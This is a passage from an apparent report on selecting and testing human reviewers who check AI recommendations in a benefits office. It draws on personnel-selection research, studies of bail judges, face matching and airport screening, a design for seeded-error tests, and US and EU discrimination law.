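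Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged this approach. Sackett and colleagues describe the criticism as being about conditions under which range restriction can be substantial among existing staff too. They agree that this can happen, but only if the employer originally hired very selectively using a method that correlates above about 0.7 with the new test. They consider it implausible that most studies met these conditions.

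Much of the argument is about cognitive ability and an old set of studies by the US Employment Service. The original analysis lacked figures for applicants, so it pooled workers from many jobs to estimate how much applicants differ. The resulting standard deviation was about 50% larger than among workers in a typical job, which led to a large correction. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues applied the same method to a newer set of studies, but reduced the estimate because applicants for one job differ less than workers in general. The resulting standard deviation was only 6% larger than among workers in a typical job. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, likewise attributed overcorrection to using national norms instead of recent data on local applicants.

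The estimate for cognitive ability has since fallen further. Sackett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that found an average correlation of .16, or .23 after corrections. They suggest the estimate fell because modern jobs involve more teamwork and less of the manufacturing work that dominated the older data. Other researchers still disagree, including Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

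The dispute makes a fairly small difference for the benefits office. If the performance being predicted were the share of errors caught, choosing the top half on cognitive ability would add about 8 percentage points with the 1998 estimate and about 4 with the newest one. Both estimates are averages over many kinds of jobs, and the correlation varies a lot between settings. Sackett and colleagues recommend using such averages to identify promising methods, not as an estimate for any particular employer.

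### Does resistance to wrong advice last?

Little is known about whether people who resist wrong advice today will still do so next year or on other kinds of cases. Researchers could check this directly by testing the same reviewers twice, some months apart, and correlating the results, but such correlations are hard to find for reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis criticise the field's dependence on one-off experiments and point out that reliance may change after people have used a system for a while.

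In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, average reliance did not rise or fall during the tasks. The researchers had expected this because participants received no feedback. But a steady average doesn't show that individuals were consistent, because it could also result from half of the participants becoming more trusting and the other half less. The most resistant people at the start might then no longer be the most resistant at the end.

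The same experiment suggests that reliance varies within a person. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to change it after seeing the advice. The likelihood of a change fell by about half a percentage point for each extra point of confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. At that rate, an official who is 40 points more confident about pensions than about self-employed income would be about 20 percentage points less likely to change her answer on a pension case. Studies by Jones and colleagues and by Benk and Miller found that feedback and screen design can also change people's responses.

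Suppose half of the variation in how many errors people catch comes from lasting differences between them, and the other half from the occasion, such as tiredness or the kind of case. Even a perfect measure of someone's performance today would then correlate at only 0.5 with their performance on another occasion. Choosing the top half of reviewers by that measure would add 8 percentage points, rather than the 16 in the table above. Nobody knows whether half is the right figure for AI review.

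### The history of "accident proneness"

For several decades, psychologists looked for tests that would identify accident-prone workers and drivers, so that employers could avoid hiring them. They did this because accidents, like automation bias, seemed to be concentrated among certain people.

Research on accident proneness began in British munitions factories during the First World War. *Accident Proneness* (Haight, 2001) reproduces the accident counts for 647 women who worked on six-inch shells in February and March 1918. If every woman had faced the same risk, the counts should have followed the Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events occur.

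| Accidents per woman | Women observed | Expected with equal risk | Expected with unequal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More women than expected had no accidents, and more than expected had three or more. The statisticians Greenwood and Yule showed that the numbers fit much better if each woman has her own average rate of accidents. Others later called this rate her accident proneness. But the researchers had not tested the women's personalities, and the data came from a mixture of factories, times and perhaps shifts, so some women may have had more dangerous work. In 1941, Irwin showed that the same distribution arises if everyone starts with equal risk and each accident makes another more likely.

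The table also implies that accident proneness would have been a weak basis for selection. Differences in the women's rates explain about a third of the variance in these counts, and chance explains the rest. Even if those differences were entirely personal and permanent, a woman's accidents in one such period would correlate at only about 0.33 with her accidents in the next.

In 1938, a report to the US House of Representatives described a small group of drivers as definitely accident prone. A popular argument was that a small share of drivers had most of the accidents. Haight calls this argument the "percentage fallacy". In 1952, about 200,000 of Britain's 6 million drivers were involved in injury accidents, so around 3% of drivers had all of that year's injury accidents. In a single hour, only about 25 drivers were involved in one. The shorter the period, the smaller the group that seems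 responsible. A manager who looks at one month of missed AI errors will also find that a few officials missed most of them, even if all the officials are equally careful.

Tests for accident proneness have predicted accidents poorly. *Accident Proneness* (Rodgers and Blanchard, 1993), a review for the US aviation authority, describes Farmer and Chambers's five-year study of 128 bus drivers. None of the correlations between test scores and accidents was significant. Farmer and Chambers then compared only the top and bottom quarters on one coordination test, found differences in three of the five years, and declared accident proneness "an established fact". In a 1975 study, personality measures correctly classified 86% of military aviators by whether they had contributed to an accident. When the researchers repeated the study on a new sample a year later, no single trait was consistently related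 to accidents.

Accident records were not very stable either. Adelstein, whose work Haight summarises, studied accidents over eleven years among South African railway shunters, who did dangerous work under fairly similar conditions. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not have significantly more than the others in the next three. The men observed for longest showed some evidence of differing in how prone they were to accidents, but chance mattered far more. Accidents at work were also unrelated to accidents at home.

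Rodgers and Blanchard found no controlled study in which psychological screening had reduced accidents. They think the idea survived partly because it let managers blame workers instead of sharing responsibility. An organisation could likewise blame missed AI errors on gullible reviewers when the real cause is a bad interface or too little time per file.

Later meta-analyses found slightly more support for personality as a predictor of safety. *Contrasting perceptual, attitudinal and dispositional approaches* found no strong relation between work accidents and workers' perceptions of safety, attitudes to safety or personality, although agreeableness predicted accidents better than perceptions or attitudes did. *A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) examined safe and unsafe behaviour instead of accidents. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and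 neuroticism each helped to explain this behaviour, but workers' perceptions of how seriously their workplace took safety accounted for most of the explained variance.

The benefits office can measure what it wants to predict much more precisely than the accident researchers could. Most workers have very few accidents, so individual records mostly reflect luck, and Rodgers and Blanchard therefore recommended predicting something more frequent, such as errors. Wrong AI recommendations are far more common than accidents, and the office can also add recommendations it knows are wrong to a reviewer's files.

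## Does testing reviewers on the task itself work better?

An employer who wants reviewers to catch an AI's errors can check how well they have caught errors so far. This is the strongest case for selection, because the employer doesn't have to guess which trait matters or whether it will affect how reviewers work. The best evidence comes from courts, passport offices and airports.

### Bail judges who could overrule an algorithm

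Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. Between 2016 and 2020, these judges decided whether to release defendants before trial in 37,855 cases. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule the algorithm for any reason, and did so for 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

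A judge may overrule the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or just because she prefers to release more people. Only the first has to do with skill at prediction, so the researchers held the release rate constant. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her with the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. With M for the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, the measure is:

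gap = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

A positive gap means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. The gap is hard to measure because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The benefits office has a similar problem if it investigates only the payments it makes, because it never learns which of the families it refused were entitled to aid.

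The researchers addressed this problem by using the other judges' results. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 13% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. The algorithm would release everyone in this group, so its estimated misconduct rate for the group is 14%. The researchers drew such lines for a range of risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

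An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, though the true share who did worse could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to almost all of them. A more cautious version of the method, which relied less on extrapolation, gave an estimate of 87% or more. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure is less certain.

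Most of these judges overruled the algorithm often, and usually for the worse, so too much trust in it was not their problem. How often they overruled it also didn't predict which of them were the better judges, so a test of resistance to AI advice would not have identified them.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances.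 A benefits official needs much the same skill to recognize which details in a file matter, such as a letter about lost wages.

An employer could not have picked out the better judges from their CVs. The two groups were similar in experience, gender, race and political affiliation. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this is a weak reason to turn them away, because it was the only significant result among eight characteristics and had a p-value of about 0.04.

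### Were the better judges just lucky?

Some judges will beat an algorithm by luck, so Angelova and colleagues corrected the 90% and 10% figures for sampling error. They also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and checked whether performance in the first half predicted performance in the second. For the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. Judges whose estimated gap was one point larger in the first half had, on average, a gap 0.69 points larger in the second.

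So the differences between judges partly persisted over time. Evidence of this kind is hard to find for people's reliance on AI. But the 0.69 estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.2), and the study covers less than four years and one version of the algorithm.

Identifying which judges improve on the algorithm is much harder. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants, roughly 16% of whom committed misconduct. With so few cases, chance alone can easily move a judge's misconduct rate by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. The researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs. A court could therefore be fairly sure that some of its judges improve on the algorithm and still select the wrong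 ones.

### Checking an algorithm's face matches

Passport offices use face recognition software to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software searches a database for the faces most similar to the applicant's, and an official decides whether any of them belongs to the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave Australian passport staff 180 lists of eight faces, which real software had chosen from more than a million photos. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant.

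The 24 ordinary passport officers got 48% of the lists right, the same as untrained participants, while seven specialist examiners got 69% right. Individual staff scored from 20% to 85%, and their scores had no significant relation to their length of service, which ranged from two months to more than twenty years. Because each person judged 180 lists, luck explains only about 5% of the variance in the ordinary officers' scores, so the test measured real differences between them, at least on that day.

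The examiners' lead of 20 points doesn't show how much selection would improve accuracy, because they had more training and could learn from working with other specialists. The passport office had no formal selection process at the time, but people who were good at the task may have been more likely to stay in it. The examiners picked a wrong face less often than everyone else, but when the applicant was on the list, they were just as likely to say that nobody matched.

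A short test can predict some of these differences. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 officers compared ID photos with the people standing at their desks and accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. Twenty-eight of the officers also took a standard test, judging 40 pairs of photos at six seconds per pair. Their scores correlated at 0.43 with how well they spotted false IDs at the desk. That is high for a four-minute test, but with so few officers the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.69. The scores didn't predict how often officers accepted genuine IDs, probably because nearly everyone did well on those.

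These officers had no advice from an algorithm. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with advice from a system that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with advice. Most people improved but didn't reach the system's own accuracy. As with the radiologists in the Harvard study, people who were better alone tended to be better with the AI, but the correlation was only 0.37.

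Fifteen participants got every pair right with the system's help. If everyone had been equally good, only about three would have done so by luck, so most of the fifteen were probably better at using the advice, at least that day. A test without AI would not have identified them, because their unaided accuracy was 86%, compared with 85% for people who only equalled the system.

Among the 37 people who only equalled the system, eight accepted everything it suggested, while another eight corrected both of its errors but also overruled it twice when it was right. An employer who looked only at assisted performance would rate these two groups the same.

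Each person saw only two wrong recommendations, far too few to measure an individual's ability to catch them. People who said beforehand that they trusted the system got an average of 1.06 of the two right, and people who didn't trust it got 1.33. Without the wrong advice, both groups got about 1.55 right on pairs like these. Those who trusted the system still improved more overall, because it was usually right.

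In a larger 2026 study, David Dobolyi, Ahmed Abbasi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgments of how similar faces looked with those of six face recognition systems. According to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, people who were better at recognising faces matched the systems' judgments at least 15% more often.

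In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi argues that employers need a measure of how good a person is at this task, just as they do for an AI model. The study supports him by showing that people differ widely in skill. But it measured agreement between people and algorithms, not whether anyone caught an algorithm's mistakes. If skilled people see faces much as the algorithm does, they may misjudge the same pairs, though the study didn't test this.

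### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports select and monitor the people who check X-ray images of bags. One selection test, the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, has 256 images, half of which contain a gun or a knife. In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT*, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger explain that a weapon is harder to see when it is rotated, when other objects overlap it or when the bag is cluttered. The ability to cope with these difficulties depends relatively little on training, which is a good reason to test it before hiring.

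CASRA (2020), a Swiss security research centre, reports that screeners chosen with the test do better on the job than screeners who never had to take it. Employers would want this comparison, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as when they joined. CASRA also has an interest in the result because it promotes the test to employers, for example by offering newsletter readers a free trial (CASRA, 2012).

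Many airports use threat image projection to test screeners on the job. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message tells her that she missed a projected threat. If she spots it, a message tells her that it was fake, so that nobody searches the passenger for it. The idea of mixing artificial signals with real ones is older than the technology. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote an earlier suggestion that this could improve people's performance as well as measure it.

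The projections give an airport a record of every screener's errors during normal work. But one screener sees only a few projections in a shift, and some weapons are much easier to spot than others. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended aggregating the data when assessing individuals. Twenty years later, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues were still studying how well the data measure performance, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

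Airport screening is a good model for testing reviewers, but it is weaker evidence about automation bias. A screener who misses a knife has failed to see it, but a benefits official who approves a wrong amount may have noticed the error and trusted the AI anyway.

### How to build a test with seeded errors

The benefits office can run a similar test with seeded errors, which are known wrong AI outputs placed among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch them. White and colleagues suggest that passport offices do much the same by inserting known matches into the lists that officials check at work.

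The office would start by collecting mistakes the AI has made, for example from appeals and audits. Two or three experienced officials would check each file independently, and the office would keep only the files where they agree on the right amount. The selection should cover both kinds of failure, such as amounts that are plainly too low and files where the AI missed a letter and raised no flag. It should also mix careless slips with errors that only someone who knows the benefit rules would notice, since the workers in the study by Beck and colleagues were far better at catching the slips.

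The office would then mix these files with others where the AI was right, and count how many errors each official catches and how many correct amounts she changes. If it does this during normal work, it needs a safeguard like the message at the airport: the software would have to block the seeded amount as soon as the official approves it, so no family receives the wrong payment.

The number of seeded errors determines how far the office can trust the scores. If n is the number of seeded errors, μ the average catch rate and τ the standard deviation of people's true catch rates, then:

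reliability = τ² / [τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/n]

The top line is the variance from real differences between people. The last term in the bottom line is the variance from luck, which shrinks as the number of seeded errors grows. With an average catch rate of 50% and a true spread of 20 points, τ² is 0.04 and μ(1 − μ) is 0.25. For five seeded errors, the luck term is (0.25 − 0.04)/5 = 0.042, so the reliability is 0.04/0.082, or about 0.49, and roughly half of the variation in scores would be luck.

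The table also shows how many percentage points the office would gain by choosing the top half of candidates, if their true catch rates never changed. The last two columns show how many files each person would have to review.

| Wrong recommendations | Reliability | Gain from choosing the top half | Files needed if 2% are wrong | Files needed if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 11 | 250 | 50 |
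| 10 | 0.66 | 13 | 500 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 14 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 15 | 2,000 | 400 |

If the AI errs in 2% of real cases, an office that waits for 20 natural errors has to track each official through about 1,000 files. Someone also has to recheck all of those files, because otherwise the office only knows about the errors that somebody noticed. Seeding errors avoids the rechecking. If one file in ten contains a seeded error, each official needs to review only 200 files, which takes four days at fifty files a day.

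Even a test with 20 errors leaves a lot of doubt about individuals. Someone who catches 16 of 20 scores 80%, but part of that is probably luck. The best estimate of her true catch rate is the average plus 0.79 times her distance from it, or about 74%. If the true spread among officials is 10 points instead of the 20 assumed in the example, the test's reliability drops from 0.79 to 0.45.

The gains in the table are too high, because people change and real files differ from test files. If catch rates on two occasions correlated at 0.64, as the judges' performance did, a test with 20 errors would add about 9 percentage points instead of 14. Work sample tests in other jobs have a correlation of 0.33 with job performance, which would mean a gain of about 5 points. That is still more than the questionnaire in the earlier example, which has a correlation of 0.2 and would add about 3 points.

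### Can a test show how people will review real cases?

People who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. The test may also make errors easier to catch by containing more of them than the real work does. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people missed about 25% of false matches when half of all pairs were false, but nearly 50% when one in ten was. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the effect stated in its title, so a candidate who does well in a quiet room with no deadline may accept more wrong advice on a busy day.

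Some people probably lose concentration sooner than others when errors are rare, so these conditions may change the ranking as well as the scores, and the office could choose the wrong people. For existing staff, the office can plant a few errors in their normal work over several months. It can't do that with applicants, so its best option is a fairly long test with realistic deadlines and mostly correct recommendations.

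Seeded errors may also differ from the AI's real errors. Mueller and colleagues point out that in many face matching experiments, the researchers invented the algorithm's mistakes. Real mistakes aren't random, because algorithms and people tend to fail on the same difficult faces. If a benefits office seeds errors by changing some correct amounts at random, those errors could be much easier to spot than real ones, and the office would then overestimate how well its staff catch real errors.

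Using real errors avoids this, but a very good system may not make enough of them. Mueller and colleagues used the real output of a face recognition system, which was right about all 160 pairs, so their experiment could test whether people accepted good advice but not whether they caught bad advice. Carragher and colleagues needed more errors than their system had made, so they reversed its answer on the pairs where it had come closest to being wrong. A benefits office could likewise look for cases that the AI only narrowly got right, if the system reports its confidence.

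Test scores may also become less useful when the AI is updated. An official may have a high score because she is good at noticing misread dates, but a new version might get dates right and instead apply an outdated income limit, which she has never had to look for. The study of bail judges doesn't show how well skill carries over between versions, because the algorithm stayed much the same throughout. The office would have to collect new errors and retest people after every major update. This is extra work, but the office would also learn from the new errors what its reviewers should look for. A questionnaire doesn't need such updates, but only because it doesn't cover the AI's errors at all.

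Some decisions have no known right answer, which makes them hard to score. Bail decisions are unusually easy to score because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But the weaker judges might have scored poorly because they cared more about preventing serious crimes than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

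Suppose a benefits official can also grant extra money to families in "exceptional hardship". Two good officials may disagree about whether a broken boiler qualifies, and an audit may not settle it. The office can still test officials with clearly wrong recommendations, such as one that ignores a medical certificate or refuses a family for a reason the rules don't allow. It would learn who catches clear errors, but not who has good judgment about cases like the boiler. If it instead scored officials by how often they agreed with a panel of senior colleagues, it would risk choosing people who think like the panel.

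## Is it fair and lawful to screen reviewers by traits?

An employer can give everyone the same test and still pass a much smaller share of one group than of another. Lawyers call this adverse impact when the groups differ by a trait the law protects, such as race or sex. Since 1978, American regulators have used a rough check for it called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.74, so this process fails the check.

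Suppose the benefits office gives its applicants a reasoning test. Scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the office sets the pass mark at the higher group's average, 50% of that group pass. The same mark is half a standard deviation above the lower group's average, so about 31% of that group pass, which is 0.62 times the higher group's rate.

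The ratio also depends on how selective the office is:

| Higher-scoring group passing | Other group passing (gap of 0.5) | Ratio (gap of 0.5) | Ratio (gap of 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 12% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.69 |

A weak test does very little to improve an office's choice of reviewers unless the office rejects many applicants, but rejecting many applicants also increases adverse impact. Even if two groups' average scores differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small, the test fails the four-fifths check if the office is selective enough.

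The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small offices. If an office picks twenty reviewers from forty candidates, split evenly between two equally good groups, the ratio of the groups' selection rates will fall below four-fifths about a third of the time by luck alone. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely at a test, but regulators can disregard one that is based on few people.

A weak test can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose scores correlate at 0.2 with the share of AI errors a reviewer catches, and a given score predicts the same share in both groups. A gap of half a standard deviation on the test then predicts a gap of only 0.1 standard deviations in the share of errors caught, or two percentage points in the earlier example. If the office could choose people by their actual performance, it would pass about 46% of the lower-scoring group instead of 31%.

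### Is the test related to the job?

Adverse impact ("disparate impact" in American law) doesn't by itself make a test illegal. The main US law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on law, sets out the steps of a lawsuit in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

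The rule goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs, although neither was significantly related to performance. Both requirements excluded Black workers, who had long received a worse education in segregated schools. The Supreme Court held that employers may use tests, but may not let them control employment decisions unless they are a reasonable measure of job performance.

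This is hard to show for a test that predicts job performance only weakly. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a test's correlation with job performance generally should be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If the true correlation is 0.2, an office needs results from about 190 people for an 80% chance of reaching that level. With forty reviewers, the chance is less than one in four. A large study could find even a correlation of 0.1 statistically significant, but the Guidelines call for close review when a test has a low correlation and a large adverse impact.

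The Guidelines also accept a test whose content is a representative sample of the job. This helps an office that tests people with seeded errors, because the job is to check benefit files for wrong amounts. The Guidelines don't allow an office to justify tests of traits such as intelligence or personality this way, so an office that uses a trait test needs evidence that scores predict job performance.

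An employer may also have to defend its pass mark. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which few women could do. In the resulting case, which Waxman, Lee and colleagues discuss in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the appeals court held that such a cutoff must reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully. It later accepted this one on the evidence. Nobody has found a score for need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) below which people can't review AI decisions.

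### American enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to its text, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, such rules push employers to consider race and keep them from using genuine job tests. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* objects that the order pushes agencies to drop existing cases and ask courts to lift the settlements they have won.

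The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, has followed the order. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* describes an enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 that shifts the agency's attention from disparate impact to intentional discrimination. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex.

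The Office of Legal Counsel goes further in its opinion of 9 June 2026, concluding that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The Office argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits will try to balance its hiring across groups. It presumes that aptitude tests are job-related and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible link to the job. On this view, even a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.1 would probably be lawful.

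According to Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the rules on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) says that under Title VII, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

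The Guidelines will probably be withdrawn soon. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule rescinding its interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules, though it still requires job-related tests based on a sound job analysis. That change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis, and makes little practical difference to private employers.

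Title VII hasn't changed. According to Epstein Becker Green, the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Rejected applicants and state agencies can still sue. National Law Review explains that withdrawing the Guidelines removes the accepted method of defending a test but leaves employers liable for the test's impact. Some states and cities are also tightening their own rules, for example by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

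A trait test is therefore risky because, although a federal agency is unlikely to challenge it, a court might still expect the kind of evidence the Guidelines describe. A well-designed test with seeded errors should be easier to defend either way.

### How American law treats each kind of test

Cognitive tests carry the greatest risk under Title VII. American researchers have long found differences between the average scores of racial groups, often larger than the half standard deviation in the example. The office can't solve this by setting a different pass mark for each group, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores by race or sex. It also can't safely discard the results once it has seen them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this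 violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The office should therefore examine alternatives before anyone takes the test. Work samples can produce gaps too, so a test with seeded errors needs the same check.

Employers may be tempted to use age instead of a test because it is easy to find out. Two experiments, one of them with Greek teachers, suggested that older people defer less to AI. An employer who believed these results would prefer older reviewers. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't prohibit favouring older workers over younger ones, though some state laws do. Rejecting older applicants on the assumption that they are worse with technology would be plainly illegal.

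To defend a neutral test that older people tend to fail, such as one with tight time limits, an employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Some appeals courts have also held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can sue over such a test. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion.

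Personality tests can conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which prohibits medical examinations before a job offer and restricts them for existing staff. A questionnaire about ordinary habits and preferences is usually not a medical examination, but one designed to reveal mental illness is. In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled against Rent-A-Center for using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test with clinical uses, to choose people for promotion. A measure of conscientiousness is probably safe, but a measure of neuroticism that asks about panic attacks or depression is much more likely to count as a medical examination. The known correlations with working alongside automation (about −.16) hardly justify that risk.

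The Act also covers tests that aren't medical. If a test of sustained attention screens out people with ADHD, the employer has to show that the test is job-related and necessary. The employer may also have to adapt the test, for example by allowing breaks, if the person could do the job with the same adjustment.

The law is clearest on genetic tests. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits employers from using genetic information in employment decisions and, with a few exceptions that don't cover selection, from asking for it. The Act has no exception for tests that predict performance, so an employer couldn't screen applicants for the DBH gene variants even if later studies confirmed the variants' effect.

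Federal law does not generally protect attitudes to AI, but they can be related to characteristics that it does protect. Surveys often find that women are warier of AI than men, so a screen that favours sceptics could have an adverse impact on men, whom Title VII also protects. The *Title VII Statute* also defines religion to include belief. An applicant may believe for religious reasons that no machine should decide whether a family gets food. An employer that wanted enthusiasts and rejected her for that belief would risk a claim of religious discrimination. A public employer would also have to avoid questions that amount to a test of political opinion.

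An office that only assigns cases among its existing staff has less to worry about, but it isn't exempt. Under the Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, choosing people for training or transfer may count as an employment decision if it leads to something like promotion. If reviewing posts are the usual route to management, choosing reviewers could fall under these rules.

### What European law requires

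Three EU directives cover most of the same protected characteristics: race and ethnic origin (2000/43); religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation (2000/78); and sex (2006/54). An apparently neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directives set no four-fifths threshold. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

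Catching errors in benefit decisions is clearly a legitimate aim, but a trait test may not be necessary if the office could test the work itself. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The court doubted that all police work required that height, and noted that Greece could instead test recruits' physical ability. An applicant rejected because of a trait questionnaire could similarly argue that the office should have tested whether she caught errors planted in sample files.

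Unlike American federal law, the EU's Directive 2000/78 protects the young as well as the old from age discrimination, so a preference for reviewers over 50 would also need justification. Member states may allow proportionate differences in treatment by age, but a benefits office would struggle to argue that it needs to use age when it can test people directly.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits employers to collecting personal data that are relevant and necessary for their purpose. Job applicants are rarely free to refuse, so their consent usually isn't a sound legal basis for collecting the data. Health and genetic data have special protection, and some countries, including Germany, ban genetic testing for employment.

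The office also has to tell applicants why it is collecting their answers, so it couldn't lawfully disguise its questionnaire as an unrelated survey, as Beck and colleagues did in their experiment. In Germany, an employer with a works council must have the council approve the contents of staff questionnaires.

If software scores the test, the AI Act may apply to the test as well as to the system under review. Annex III lists AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate job candidates, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor their performance. This could cover an AI that rates applicants' written reasons for overruling a recommendation, or one that sends difficult files to the officials it predicts will check them best. A questionnaire with a fixed scoring key is generally not an AI system, so it would fall outside these rules.

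A high-risk test would need human oversight once the duties apply in December 2027. The office would then need someone to review the AI that selects its reviewers, and that person might accept wrong scores too. The GDPR also restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, so the office shouldn't let software reject applicants unless a person genuinely considers the result.

### Is it fair to the candidates?

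A lawful test can still be unfair. One objection is that the office rejects a candidate because of how other people with similar scores behave, even if she has never accepted a wrong recommendation herself. With a correlation of 0.2, the office in the earlier example turns away nine of its twenty better candidates, and none of the nine gets a chance to show that the prediction was wrong.

Defenders of screening can reply that all hiring depends on such predictions. A degree or a good interview only makes good work more likely, and an office with forty candidates for twenty posts has to reject half of them on some basis.

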